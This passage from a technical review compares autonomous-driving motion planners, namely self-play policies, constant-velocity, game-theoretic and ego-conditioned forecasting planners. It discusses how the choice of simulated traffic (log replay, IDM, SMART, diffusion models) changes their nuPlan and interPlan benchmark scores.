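The first part is the ordinary self-play loss. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the anchor's action probabilities and the policy's, averaged over the situations the policy gets into. Suppose the anchor brakes 80 per cent of the time in some situation and otherwise holds its speed. A policy that brakes 10 per cent of the time has a divergence of 1.36, and one that brakes 60 per cent of the time has 0.09. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the divergence matters relative to arriving quickly and safely.

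Cornelisse and colleagues used a simple reward of 1 point for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, so any resemblance to human driving had to come from the anchor. They compared policies on 10,000 new scenes in which the surrounding traffic replayed recorded human driving.

| | Self-play alone | With 30 minutes of human driving |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% |
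| Runs that left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 |

The realism score comes from Waymo's test of how closely simulated traffic matches recorded traffic. The anchored policy also kept longer gaps, yielded more at junctions, had milder collisions and took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a run, against 3.8 for self-play alone. However, it left the road more than twice as often, so overall safety improved less than the collision figures did.

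The collision test is also a poor measure of coordination, because a policy can do very well on it without ever having met a driver who reacts. Cornelisse and colleagues trained other policies against replayed traffic, which never responds, and these policies caused collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of runs. In the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored policies' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent.

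Self-play can produce human-like driving without human data. *SPACeR* (2025) anchors its policy to a large model of recorded traffic, and in Wu and colleagues' comparison it scored 0.741 for vehicle realism. TerraZero scored 0.740 without using any recorded driving, but it did worse on pedestrians and cyclists, scoring 0.688 to SPACeR's 0.729. A policy that matches the overall statistics of human traffic may still not share people's conventions in a particular standoff.

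### Responses that the car never computes

A self-play policy can influence other drivers without predicting what they will do. In the earlier example, edging over was worthwhile because it raised to 60 per cent the chance that the driver behind would make room. If the simulated drivers behave this way, edging over earns more reward in training, so the policy learns to do it more often without the trained network having to store the 60 per cent figure.

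While driving, the car feeds each new observation through the network and carries out the resulting action, without running a search or comparing forecasts. By contrast, the INTERACT planner that Distelzweig and colleagues built at Bosch forecasts how others would react to each of several manoeuvres, then adjusts each manoeuvre using the forecast for that manoeuvre before choosing one.

Mistakes about other drivers are harder to find and correct in a self-play policy. If people make room only 10 per cent of the time after the car edges over, the car should stay in its lane. An engineer can read and change that probability in INTERACT's forecasts or in a game-theoretic planner's model of the driver. In a self-play policy, the mistake is spread across millions of network weights. The engineer can adjust the reward weights that the policy receives as input, which changes its general driving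 style, or change the simulated drivers and retrain the policy.

After training, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues removed one vehicle at a time from a scene and measured how much the policy's action probabilities and the critic's estimate changed. This shows which vehicles affect a decision, but not whether the decision relies on one of them braking.

Self-play and game-theoretic planning also support different safety arguments. A game-theoretic planner can treat collision avoidance as a constraint, so its designers can argue that a plan is safe as long as the other drivers behave as modelled. That model may be wrong, but it is explicit. In self-play, training weighs a penalty for collisions against progress, and the evidence for safety is a crash rate among particular simulated drivers. Engineers have to measure that rate again after retraining.

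An independent checker, such as one based on reachable sets, could block dangerous actions, but it would need a trajectory to check, and GIGAFLOW's policy outputs only the next change in acceleration. For nuPlan, which requires trajectories, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues produced them by simulating every vehicle a short time ahead with copies of the policy. A checker could test such a trajectory against everything the real drivers might do, but the guarantee would then come from a program that treats those drivers as passive.

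## Does modelling other drivers' responses improve driving, and can present tests show it?

Researchers have tested most interactive planners only in simulation, where the result depends on what controls the surrounding cars. A planner that predicts that other drivers will make room does badly if the simulated cars cannot do so, even if it would do well among human drivers. If the simulated cars always make room, it looks better than it is.

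### Traffic that repeats a recording

The simplest test method is log replay, in which surrounding vehicles repeat their recorded motion. Researchers don't need a model of other drivers, and every surrounding vehicle moves as a real one once did, but none of them can respond to the ego vehicle.

Suppose the earlier merge example comes from a recording in which the human driver stayed in the old lane. The rear driver had no reason to slow down, so the replayed rear car holds 25 metres a second. A planner that models responses might merge because it predicts that the rear car will slow down, but the replayed car doesn't, and the ego vehicle ends up a few metres in front of it. If the ego vehicle then brakes at all, the rear car will probably hit it. A planner that waits in the old lane gets a better score, even if most real drivers would have made room.

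Log replay can also overrate a planner. If the recorded human driver merged, the rear car slows down as it did in the recording, even for a planner that cuts in without indicating. The method therefore favours planners that do what the recorded driver did at the same moment.

*When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that on nuPlan, the human driver's recorded trajectory scores 94 out of 100 when the other cars replay their recordings, but only 80 when a formula controls them. Part of that drop occurs because the replayed human cannot brake for the simulated cars. Similarly, *CaRL* (2025) reports that planners trained to imitate human driving score between 85 and 90 in replayed traffic but have difficulty adapting to traffic that reacts.

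NAVSIM, a benchmark for planners that work from camera and lidar data, also uses traffic that doesn't react. The planner proposes one trajectory, and the simulator plays it out for four seconds while everyone else follows the recording. The score is

$$\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+5\,\text{EP}+2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

NC falls to 0 if the ego vehicle causes a collision with another vehicle, and DAC falls to 0 if it leaves the drivable area. TTC measures whether it keeps a safe time to collision, EP measures progress from 0 to 1, and C measures whether the ride is comfortable. A planner that waits safely and makes 60 per cent of the possible progress scores $(5+3+2)/12=0.83$. A planner that merges scores 1 if the recorded driver made room and 0 if the two collide. Merging is therefore better only if the recorded driver made room more than 83 per cent of the time, and the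 planner cannot change that percentage.

### Traffic that follows a formula

nuPlan offers log replay and a reactive mode. In the reactive mode, as *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains, surrounding cars follow the centre of their lane and set their speed with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). This formula gives a car's acceleration:

$$a=a_{\max}\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right],\qquad s^*=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{a_{\max}\,b}}.$$

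Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ is its desired speed, and $s$ is its distance from the vehicle in front. The desired distance $s^*$ combines a minimum gap $s_0$, a time gap $T$, and an extra margin that grows with the closing speed $\Delta v$. The car's maximum acceleration is $a_{\max}$, and its comfortable braking rate is $b$.

For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s follows another at the same speed, 20 metres ahead. The first car has a desired speed of 15 m/s, with $a_{\max}=1$ m/s², $s_0=2$ metres and $T=1.5$ seconds. Its desired distance is 17 metres, and the formula gives an acceleration of 0.08 m/s², so it hardly changes speed. If the ego vehicle then indicates and drifts towards the first car's lane, that car does not respond, because the formula includes only the vehicle in front. Once the simulator treats the ego vehicle as the one in front, 8 metres ahead, the formula gives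 −3.7 m/s² and the car brakes hard.

An IDM car therefore never makes room before another car cuts in, but always brakes afterwards if necessary. In this traffic, a planner gains nothing by edging over to see whether a driver will yield, but it can cut in abruptly as long as the car behind has enough distance to brake. Hagedorn and colleagues warn that planners can exploit this. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) also notes that the formula can make traffic behave unnaturally. Even in nuPlan's reactive mode, pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements, because nuPlan's developers found pedestrian and cyclist behaviour too uncooperative to model easily.

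Each nuPlan test drive lasts 15 seconds. The score combines progress, time to collision, comfort and similar measures, and falls to zero if the ego vehicle causes a crash or leaves the drivable area. Researchers mostly use the following sets of scenarios:

- Val14 has 1,118 scenarios of 14 types, most of them routine.
- Test14-random draws scenarios at random from the same types.
- Test14-hard has the 20 scenarios of each type, out of 100, on which a planner called PDM-Closed did worst.
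- interPlan has scenarios that researchers made harder by hand, for example by adding parked cars, jaywalkers or dense traffic. The full set has 335, but most studies use 80 of them or a set of 30 lane changes.

Because of how researchers chose its scenarios, Test14-hard puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage against every other planner.

### Traffic that has learned from people

Hagedorn and colleagues replaced the IDM cars with SMART, which generates traffic motion token by token. SMART cars can change lanes, turn around and stop at the roadside, and they react to vehicles in neighbouring lanes. On Waymo's realism test, SMART scores 0.76 and IDM scores 0.62.

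The study compared 13 planners, and nearly all of them did worse in SMART traffic. On Val14, the average score fell by about 5 points for planners that imitate people, 3 for planners that combine learning with rules, and 2 for purely rule-based ones. On Test14-hard, though, imitation planners lost the least. Scores for lane changes and some turns fell less than others or rose, because SMART cars react to a vehicle trying to enter their lane.

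Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) did a similar experiment in *nuPlan-R*, with traffic from a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it into trajectories. The table gives scores on Test14-hard in all three kinds of traffic. The first two columns come from Hagedorn and colleagues. Peng and colleagues' own IDM scores differ from those in the first column by little more than a point.

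| Driver of the ego vehicle | IDM traffic | SMART traffic | Diffusion traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human trajectory | 69 | 64 | 86 |
| PDM-Closed, which follows rules | 76 | 74 | 67 |
| Diffusion Planner, which imitates people | 68 | 63 | 76 |
| PlanTF, which imitates people | 59 | 58 | 73 |

PDM-Closed scores 11 points higher than Diffusion Planner in SMART traffic but 8 points lower in diffusion traffic. Both research teams present their traffic as more realistic than IDM, so we cannot use realism alone to decide which ranking to believe.

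A likely reason for the disagreement is that in nuPlan-R, only the vehicles most relevant to the ego vehicle react, while the rest replay their recordings. This keeps the scene close to what happened on the road, which suits planners trained to imitate the recorded driver. The recorded human trajectory gains the most, scoring 17 points higher than it does in IDM traffic.

The choice of simulated traffic matters even more for planners that model responses. In the ten interPlan lane changes with the densest traffic, DTPP, which conditions its forecasts on the ego plan, scored 73 among IDM cars and PDM-Closed scored 62. Among SMART cars, DTPP fell to 24 and PDM-Closed to 46. With only ten scenarios, a single failed run can lower the average by up to 10 points, so one or two unlucky runs can't explain DTPP's 49-point fall.

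A fairer comparison would run the same scene several times and change only the other drivers. *Getting SMARTER for Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Alban, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator in which researchers can do this by switching any replayed vehicle to one that reacts.

### How far a constant-velocity forecast gets

PDM-Closed, which won nuPlan's 2023 competition, is the best-known evidence against a large benefit from modelling other drivers' responses. It assumes that all other vehicles keep a constant velocity. The planner generates 15 candidate plans based on the centre line of its lane, combining five target speeds with three sideways offsets, and uses the IDM formula to control the speed in each. It then simulates and scores every candidate and drives the best one.

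PDM-Closed forecasts other vehicles more crudely than GameFormer and DTPP, which both model interaction, but it scores much higher on Val14 in reactive traffic. It scores 92.12, compared with 79.78 for GameFormer, a network that refines all agents' trajectories together over several rounds, and 66.09 for DTPP.

However, these planners also differ in how they rank candidate plans. PDM-Closed uses a formula very similar to nuPlan's own score, so it optimises almost exactly what the benchmark measures. DTPP uses a cost function learned from human driving. DTPP's result also depends heavily on which scenarios are chosen, since it scores 89.78 on a set of 200 that all involve moving traffic.

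On interPlan's 80 scenarios, PDM-Closed scores only 41.88. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, describes causes simpler than the constant-velocity forecast. PDM-Closed usually stops behind a parked car, and in ten overtaking scenarios it got past only in the one without oncoming traffic. With jaywalkers, it did worse than a planner that uses the IDM formula alone, partly because it looks only two seconds ahead.

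It also cannot change lanes, because all its candidates follow the lane it is in. It still scores about 62 on the lane-change scenarios at every traffic density by staying safely in its lane, and no other planner tested on them in 2024 scored higher.

### Planners with perfect forecasts

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, tested whether better forecasts lead to better driving. They ran each planner with its own forecasts, with perfect ones and with none. The planners included DTPP, GameFormer and DIPP, in which a network forecasts traffic and drafts a plan that an optimiser then improves.

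The perfect forecast in replayed traffic was the recording. In reactive traffic, it was the path each IDM car would take in response to the ego vehicle's plan, which is what ego-conditioned prediction is meant to estimate. This differs from the perfect forecast in Trautman and Krause's argument, where nobody reacts to the robot. The table gives the scores in reactive traffic.

| Planner | Val14: own forecasts | Val14: perfect | Val14: none | interPlan: own forecasts | interPlan: perfect | interPlan: none |
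|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTPP | 68.23 | 64.04 | 54.81 | 37.27 | 25.12 | 21.72 |
| GameFormer | 34.98 | 34.82 | 26.71 | 4.10 | 3.28 | 3.28 |
| GameFormer with DIPP | 80.95 | 81.15 | 51.14 | 21.26 | 19.00 | 13.19 |
| DIPP | 77.65 | 79.02 | 56.86 | 21.25 | 12.90 | 13.07 |

Nearly every planner did worse without forecasts, but perfect forecasts raised no score by more than 1.4 points and lowered all four scores on interPlan. In one scene, DTPP avoided a crossing pedestrian when it used its own inaccurate forecasts but hit the pedestrian when given perfect ones.

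PDM-Closed makes its forecast before it has a plan for other drivers to respond to, so it could not be given perfect forecasts in reactive traffic. In replayed traffic, perfect forecasts raised its Val14 score from 92.84 to 93.80, recovering only about one of the seven points it had been losing.

Distelzweig and colleagues blame weak candidate plans. A planner cannot use even an exact forecast of a gap in the next lane if none of its candidates changes lanes. To test this, they had several learned planners generate 15 candidates each and used PDM-Closed's scoring to choose between them. On interPlan, candidates from Diffusion Planner scored 25.76 and those from GameFormer with DIPP scored 19.09, both well below the 41.88 PDM-Closed scored with its own candidates.

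They then kept the constant-velocity forecasts and improved the candidates with a planner called SPDM, which adds smooth paths into the other lanes along the route, at several speeds. With 60 candidates, SPDM scored 63.66 on interPlan, compared with 42.96 for PDM-Closed with 60 candidates in its own lane. On Val14, SPDM scored 91.60, slightly below PDM-Closed.

This is strong evidence that the candidate plans limited these planners' performance, but it doesn't show that responses are unimportant. A learned planner's cost function may suit its own noisy forecasts and work poorly with exact ones, which could explain why DTPP got worse. The perfect forecasts also described IDM cars, which brake only for the vehicle in front, so there was little response to predict.

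### Adding a game to good candidates

SPDM makes it possible to separate the effect of modelling responses from the effect of better candidates. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, built BIBeR on top of it. BIBeR takes 128 of SPDM's candidates for the ego vehicle and five forecast trajectories for each surrounding vehicle, then lets the vehicles take turns responding to one another. No vehicle gets new trajectories. Instead, each turn changes the weights of the existing ones:

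$$w_i^{k+1}=w_i^k\,e^{\,c_i R_i^k}.$$

$R_i^k$ is the reward of a trajectory for vehicle $i$ in round $k$, and it falls if the trajectory conflicts with those the other vehicles are likely to follow. The confidence $c_i$ depends on how well BIBeR's adjusted forecasts have matched that vehicle's recent motion, compared with the original forecasts. If another driver repeatedly departs from the game's predictions, $c_i$ shrinks and the planner relies more on the original forecast.

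The table compares BIBeR with SPDM, which assumes constant velocities and no responses.

| Scenarios and traffic | SPDM | BIBeR |
|---|---|---|
| interPlan lane changes, SMART traffic | 63.40 | 70.03 |
| Test14-hard, SMART traffic | 75.01 | 75.72 |
| Val14, SMART traffic | 88.53 | 87.36 |
| Test14-random, SMART traffic | 89.50 | 86.50 |
| interPlan lane changes, IDM traffic | 84.07 | 81.17 |

In SMART traffic, where cars can react across lanes, BIBeR gained 6.6 points on lane changes and lost 1 to 3 points on more routine driving. If those figures held in general, BIBeR would score higher overall only when difficult lane changes made up more than about 15 to 30 per cent of the scenarios. A planner could avoid the trade-off by modelling responses only where they matter, but it would first have to recognise those situations.

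In IDM traffic, BIBeR did worse than SPDM even on lane changes. BIBeR did better with a filter that first removed candidates that looked bad under constant-velocity forecasts. This version, BIBeR-CV, scored 84.53 on the lane changes, half a point more than SPDM. On Val14 it scored 92.75, compared with 89.79 without the filter.

Distelzweig and colleagues argue that IDM cars behave more like constant-velocity cars than like the human drivers the predictor learned from. That is plausible, but their measurement only weakly supports it. They compared forecast errors only a tenth of a second ahead, and almost any car keeps a nearly constant velocity for that long. The constant-velocity forecast was also more accurate than the learned one in SMART traffic.

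Another BIBeR result suggests that the game itself adds little in ordinary traffic. On Test14-random, BIBeR scored 61.88 before the first round, 89.89 after one round and 90.92 after ten. The ego vehicle always goes first, so in the first round it responds to forecasts not yet adjusted to its plan, as in ordinary predict-then-plan. The next nine rounds, in which the vehicles respond to one another, added about one point.

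### INTERACT

The clearest published test of ego-conditioned prediction is in INTERACT, where Distelzweig and colleagues changed the forecast and kept the rest of the planner the same. They assume that other drivers react more to what a car is trying to do than to its exact path. Two slightly different ways of merging ahead of a driver should therefore get much the same response, so one forecast can cover both.

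The planner first combines the lanes on the map with five speed profiles to create many possible trajectories. It keeps five, called anchors, that differ as much as possible. For example, one might stay behind a lorry, another merge early and another merge late. SMART then forecasts the traffic once for each anchor, using the anchor's movements instead of the tokens SMART would have picked for the ego vehicle.

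Next, the planner improves each anchor separately. It tries 24 variations of the steering and acceleration, keeps the best six, generates new variations around those and repeats this ten times. For anchor $i$, it looks for controls $u$ that maximise

$$J_i(u)=S\bigl(\tau(u),\hat Y_i\bigr)-\lambda\,\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl\lVert \tau_t(u)-\tau_t^{\,i}\bigr\rVert.$$

$S$ is the driving score of the trajectory $\tau(u)$ against the forecast $\hat Y_i$. The second term subtracts a penalty for the average distance between $\tau(u)$ and the anchor $\tau^i$. This penalty creates what optimisation researchers call a trust region. With $\lambda=0.1$, a trajectory that is on average two metres from its anchor loses 0.2.

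The penalty is there because the forecast describes how others would respond to the anchor. If the optimiser turned a gentle merge into an aggressive one, the plan would still rely on the forecast response to the gentle merge. Removing the penalty increased the car's progress but lowered the safety measure based on time to collision by 6.3 points on Test14-hard and 6.7 on the lane changes.

INTERACT scores 93.18 on Val14, 85.28 on Test14-hard and 89.07 on interPlan's lane changes. Distelzweig and colleagues tested how much of this comes from conditioning by replacing the conditioned forecasts with two alternatives. The table shows how the score changed.

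| Forecast used instead | Test14-hard | interPlan lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| SMART, not conditioned on the ego plan | +0.14 | −4.36 |
| Constant velocity | −1.24 | −3.79 |

Conditioning the learned forecast made no real difference on Test14-hard. On the lane changes, it raised the score by about 4 points, mostly because the car made faster progress. Without conditioning, the learned forecast did no better on the lane changes than a constant-velocity forecast.

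PDM-Closed scores 61.55 on the same lane changes. INTERACT would score about 85 with constant-velocity forecasts, which is 24 points more, and conditioning adds another 4. Most of INTERACT's improvement over PDM-Closed comes from being able to change lanes and choosing better trajectories.

The 4-point difference is also uncertain, because the test used only 30 lane-change scenarios, ten at each traffic density, and the paper gives no margin of error. None of the three versions caused a collision in these scenarios. The constant-velocity version's time-to-collision result was 3.33 points worse, or one scenario in 30.

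These scores come from IDM traffic, where the car behind does not react while the ego vehicle is still in the next lane but always brakes once the ego vehicle is in front. A conditioned forecast that predicts braking after a merge will therefore usually be right. Some human drivers would speed up to close the gap, so in human traffic the same forecast could be less useful or could cause crashes. But people also sometimes make room before the merge, which IDM cars never do, so the benefit could instead be larger.

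INTERACT's lead depends on which interPlan scenarios are counted. On the usual 80, it scores 58.29, behind SPDM with constant-velocity forecasts at 63.66 and the self-play policy TerraZero at 70.87. On the full set of 335, it leads TerraZero by 79.11 to 71.31. nuPlan requires a new plan every 100 milliseconds, but INTERACT takes about 236 milliseconds to produce one, even when the computer handles all the anchors in parallel. Most of that time goes to forecasting five seconds ahead, which takes ten steps of 17.2 milliseconds each.

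Much of the evidence on both sides comes from one group of researchers at Bosch and the University of Freiburg. Distelzweig is the first author of the perfect-forecast study, BIBeR and INTERACT, and a co-author of the study of SMART traffic. The disagreement is therefore less likely to reflect rival teams promoting their own methods, but other groups have yet to repeat the key comparisons.

### How often a response matters

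These results are easier to reconcile if other drivers' responses matter in only a few situations. Lane changes are one of Val14's 14 scenario types. If conditioning raised the score on every lane change by 4.36 points and changed nothing else, the Val14 average would rise by only about 0.3. The actual rise would be smaller, because most recorded lane changes happen where there is already a gap. A benchmark of mostly routine driving could not detect such an improvement, and a planner could rank first on it without ever negotiating a merge.

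The problem can matter on the road even if its average effect in tests is low. A nuPlan scenario ends after 15 seconds, so a car that fails to merge only loses some progress points. A real car that cannot merge misses its exit or stops at the end of the slip road with traffic behind it. If one merge in 200 needs another driver to make room, a car that merges 20 times a day will get stuck about once every ten days, and a fleet of 1,000 such cars will get stuck about 100 times a day.

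### Whether simulated drivers respond like people

More interactive scenarios would help only if the simulated drivers respond as people do, and present measures of realism don't establish this. They check whether speeds, distances and collisions are similar overall to those in recordings, but recordings don't show how a driver would have responded to a merge that didn't happen.

The way researchers run the traffic models can also remove some of the uncertainty about how drivers will respond. Hagedorn and colleagues made SMART pick the most probable movement at every step to make the tests repeatable. If a driver would slow down 60 per cent of the time and hold speed otherwise, the simulated driver may then slow down every time. A planner that assumes the most likely response would look safe in that test, but on the road it would be wrong about the driver's response four times in ten.

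Another difficulty is that SMART is used both to simulate traffic and to make predictions inside planners. A planner that forecasts with SMART and drives in SMART traffic would have nearly perfect forecasts, whether or not SMART drives like people. INTERACT avoids this by using IDM traffic, and BIBeR by using a different predictor. BIBeR's gain of 6.6 points in SMART traffic is probably the best simulated evidence that modelling responses helps with lane changes, although it too was measured on 30 scenarios.

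### What probing adds

A benchmark score doesn't show whether a learned driving policy forecasts what other vehicles will do. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for such forecasts inside a network trained to imitate recorded drivers, one trained by reinforcement learning, and SMART.

Linear probes are simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. Their task here was to predict which square of a grid around the ego vehicle another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. The grid was 8 by 8, with squares 12.5 metres wide. If a probe can do this better from the network's activity than from the network's raw inputs, the network has probably computed something useful about the other vehicle's future.

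With more training data, the networks got better at ignoring distant vehicles, but not at identifying nearby ones about to become dangerous. In simulated collisions, the signal for the area close to the ego vehicle became strong only in the last second. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the policies detect the danger too late. But their analysis includes only runs that ended in a crash, so it may leave out runs in which a policy detected the danger earlier and avoided the crash.

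They also removed the surrounding vehicles. The policies then left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though driving ought to have been easier. The policies had evidently come to rely on other traffic in ways unrelated to avoiding it, perhaps as a guide to where the road goes.

In the most relevant experiment, Jeon and colleagues altered a network's internal description of another vehicle so that the probe forecast a different position for it, then used a second probe to read the ego vehicle's plan. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning policy and 40 of 64 for SMART. If the new position was in the ego vehicle's path, the new plan was often to slow down or swerve. The plan often became safer when the change corrected a wrong forecast.

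The networks therefore do use their forecasts to plan, at least sometimes. But only 34 of the 181 cases corrected a mistake, and five of those involved the reinforcement-learning policy. In the other 147, the researchers invented a conflict to see whether the plan would react. They also judged the plan that the probe read from the network, not how the car then drove.

This is compatible with the finding that perfect forecasts don't help. Jeon and colleagues changed a forecast in the form that the network had learned to use, whereas the perfect-forecast study replaced a planner's forecasts with ones that the rest of the planner may not have been able to use well. In some of the probed scenes, the plan also stayed close to what the human driver did even though the forecast of the other vehicle was wrong. Such errors seem not to matter in much of everyday driving, which would also explain why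 a planner can score 92 points on Val14 with a constant-velocity forecast.
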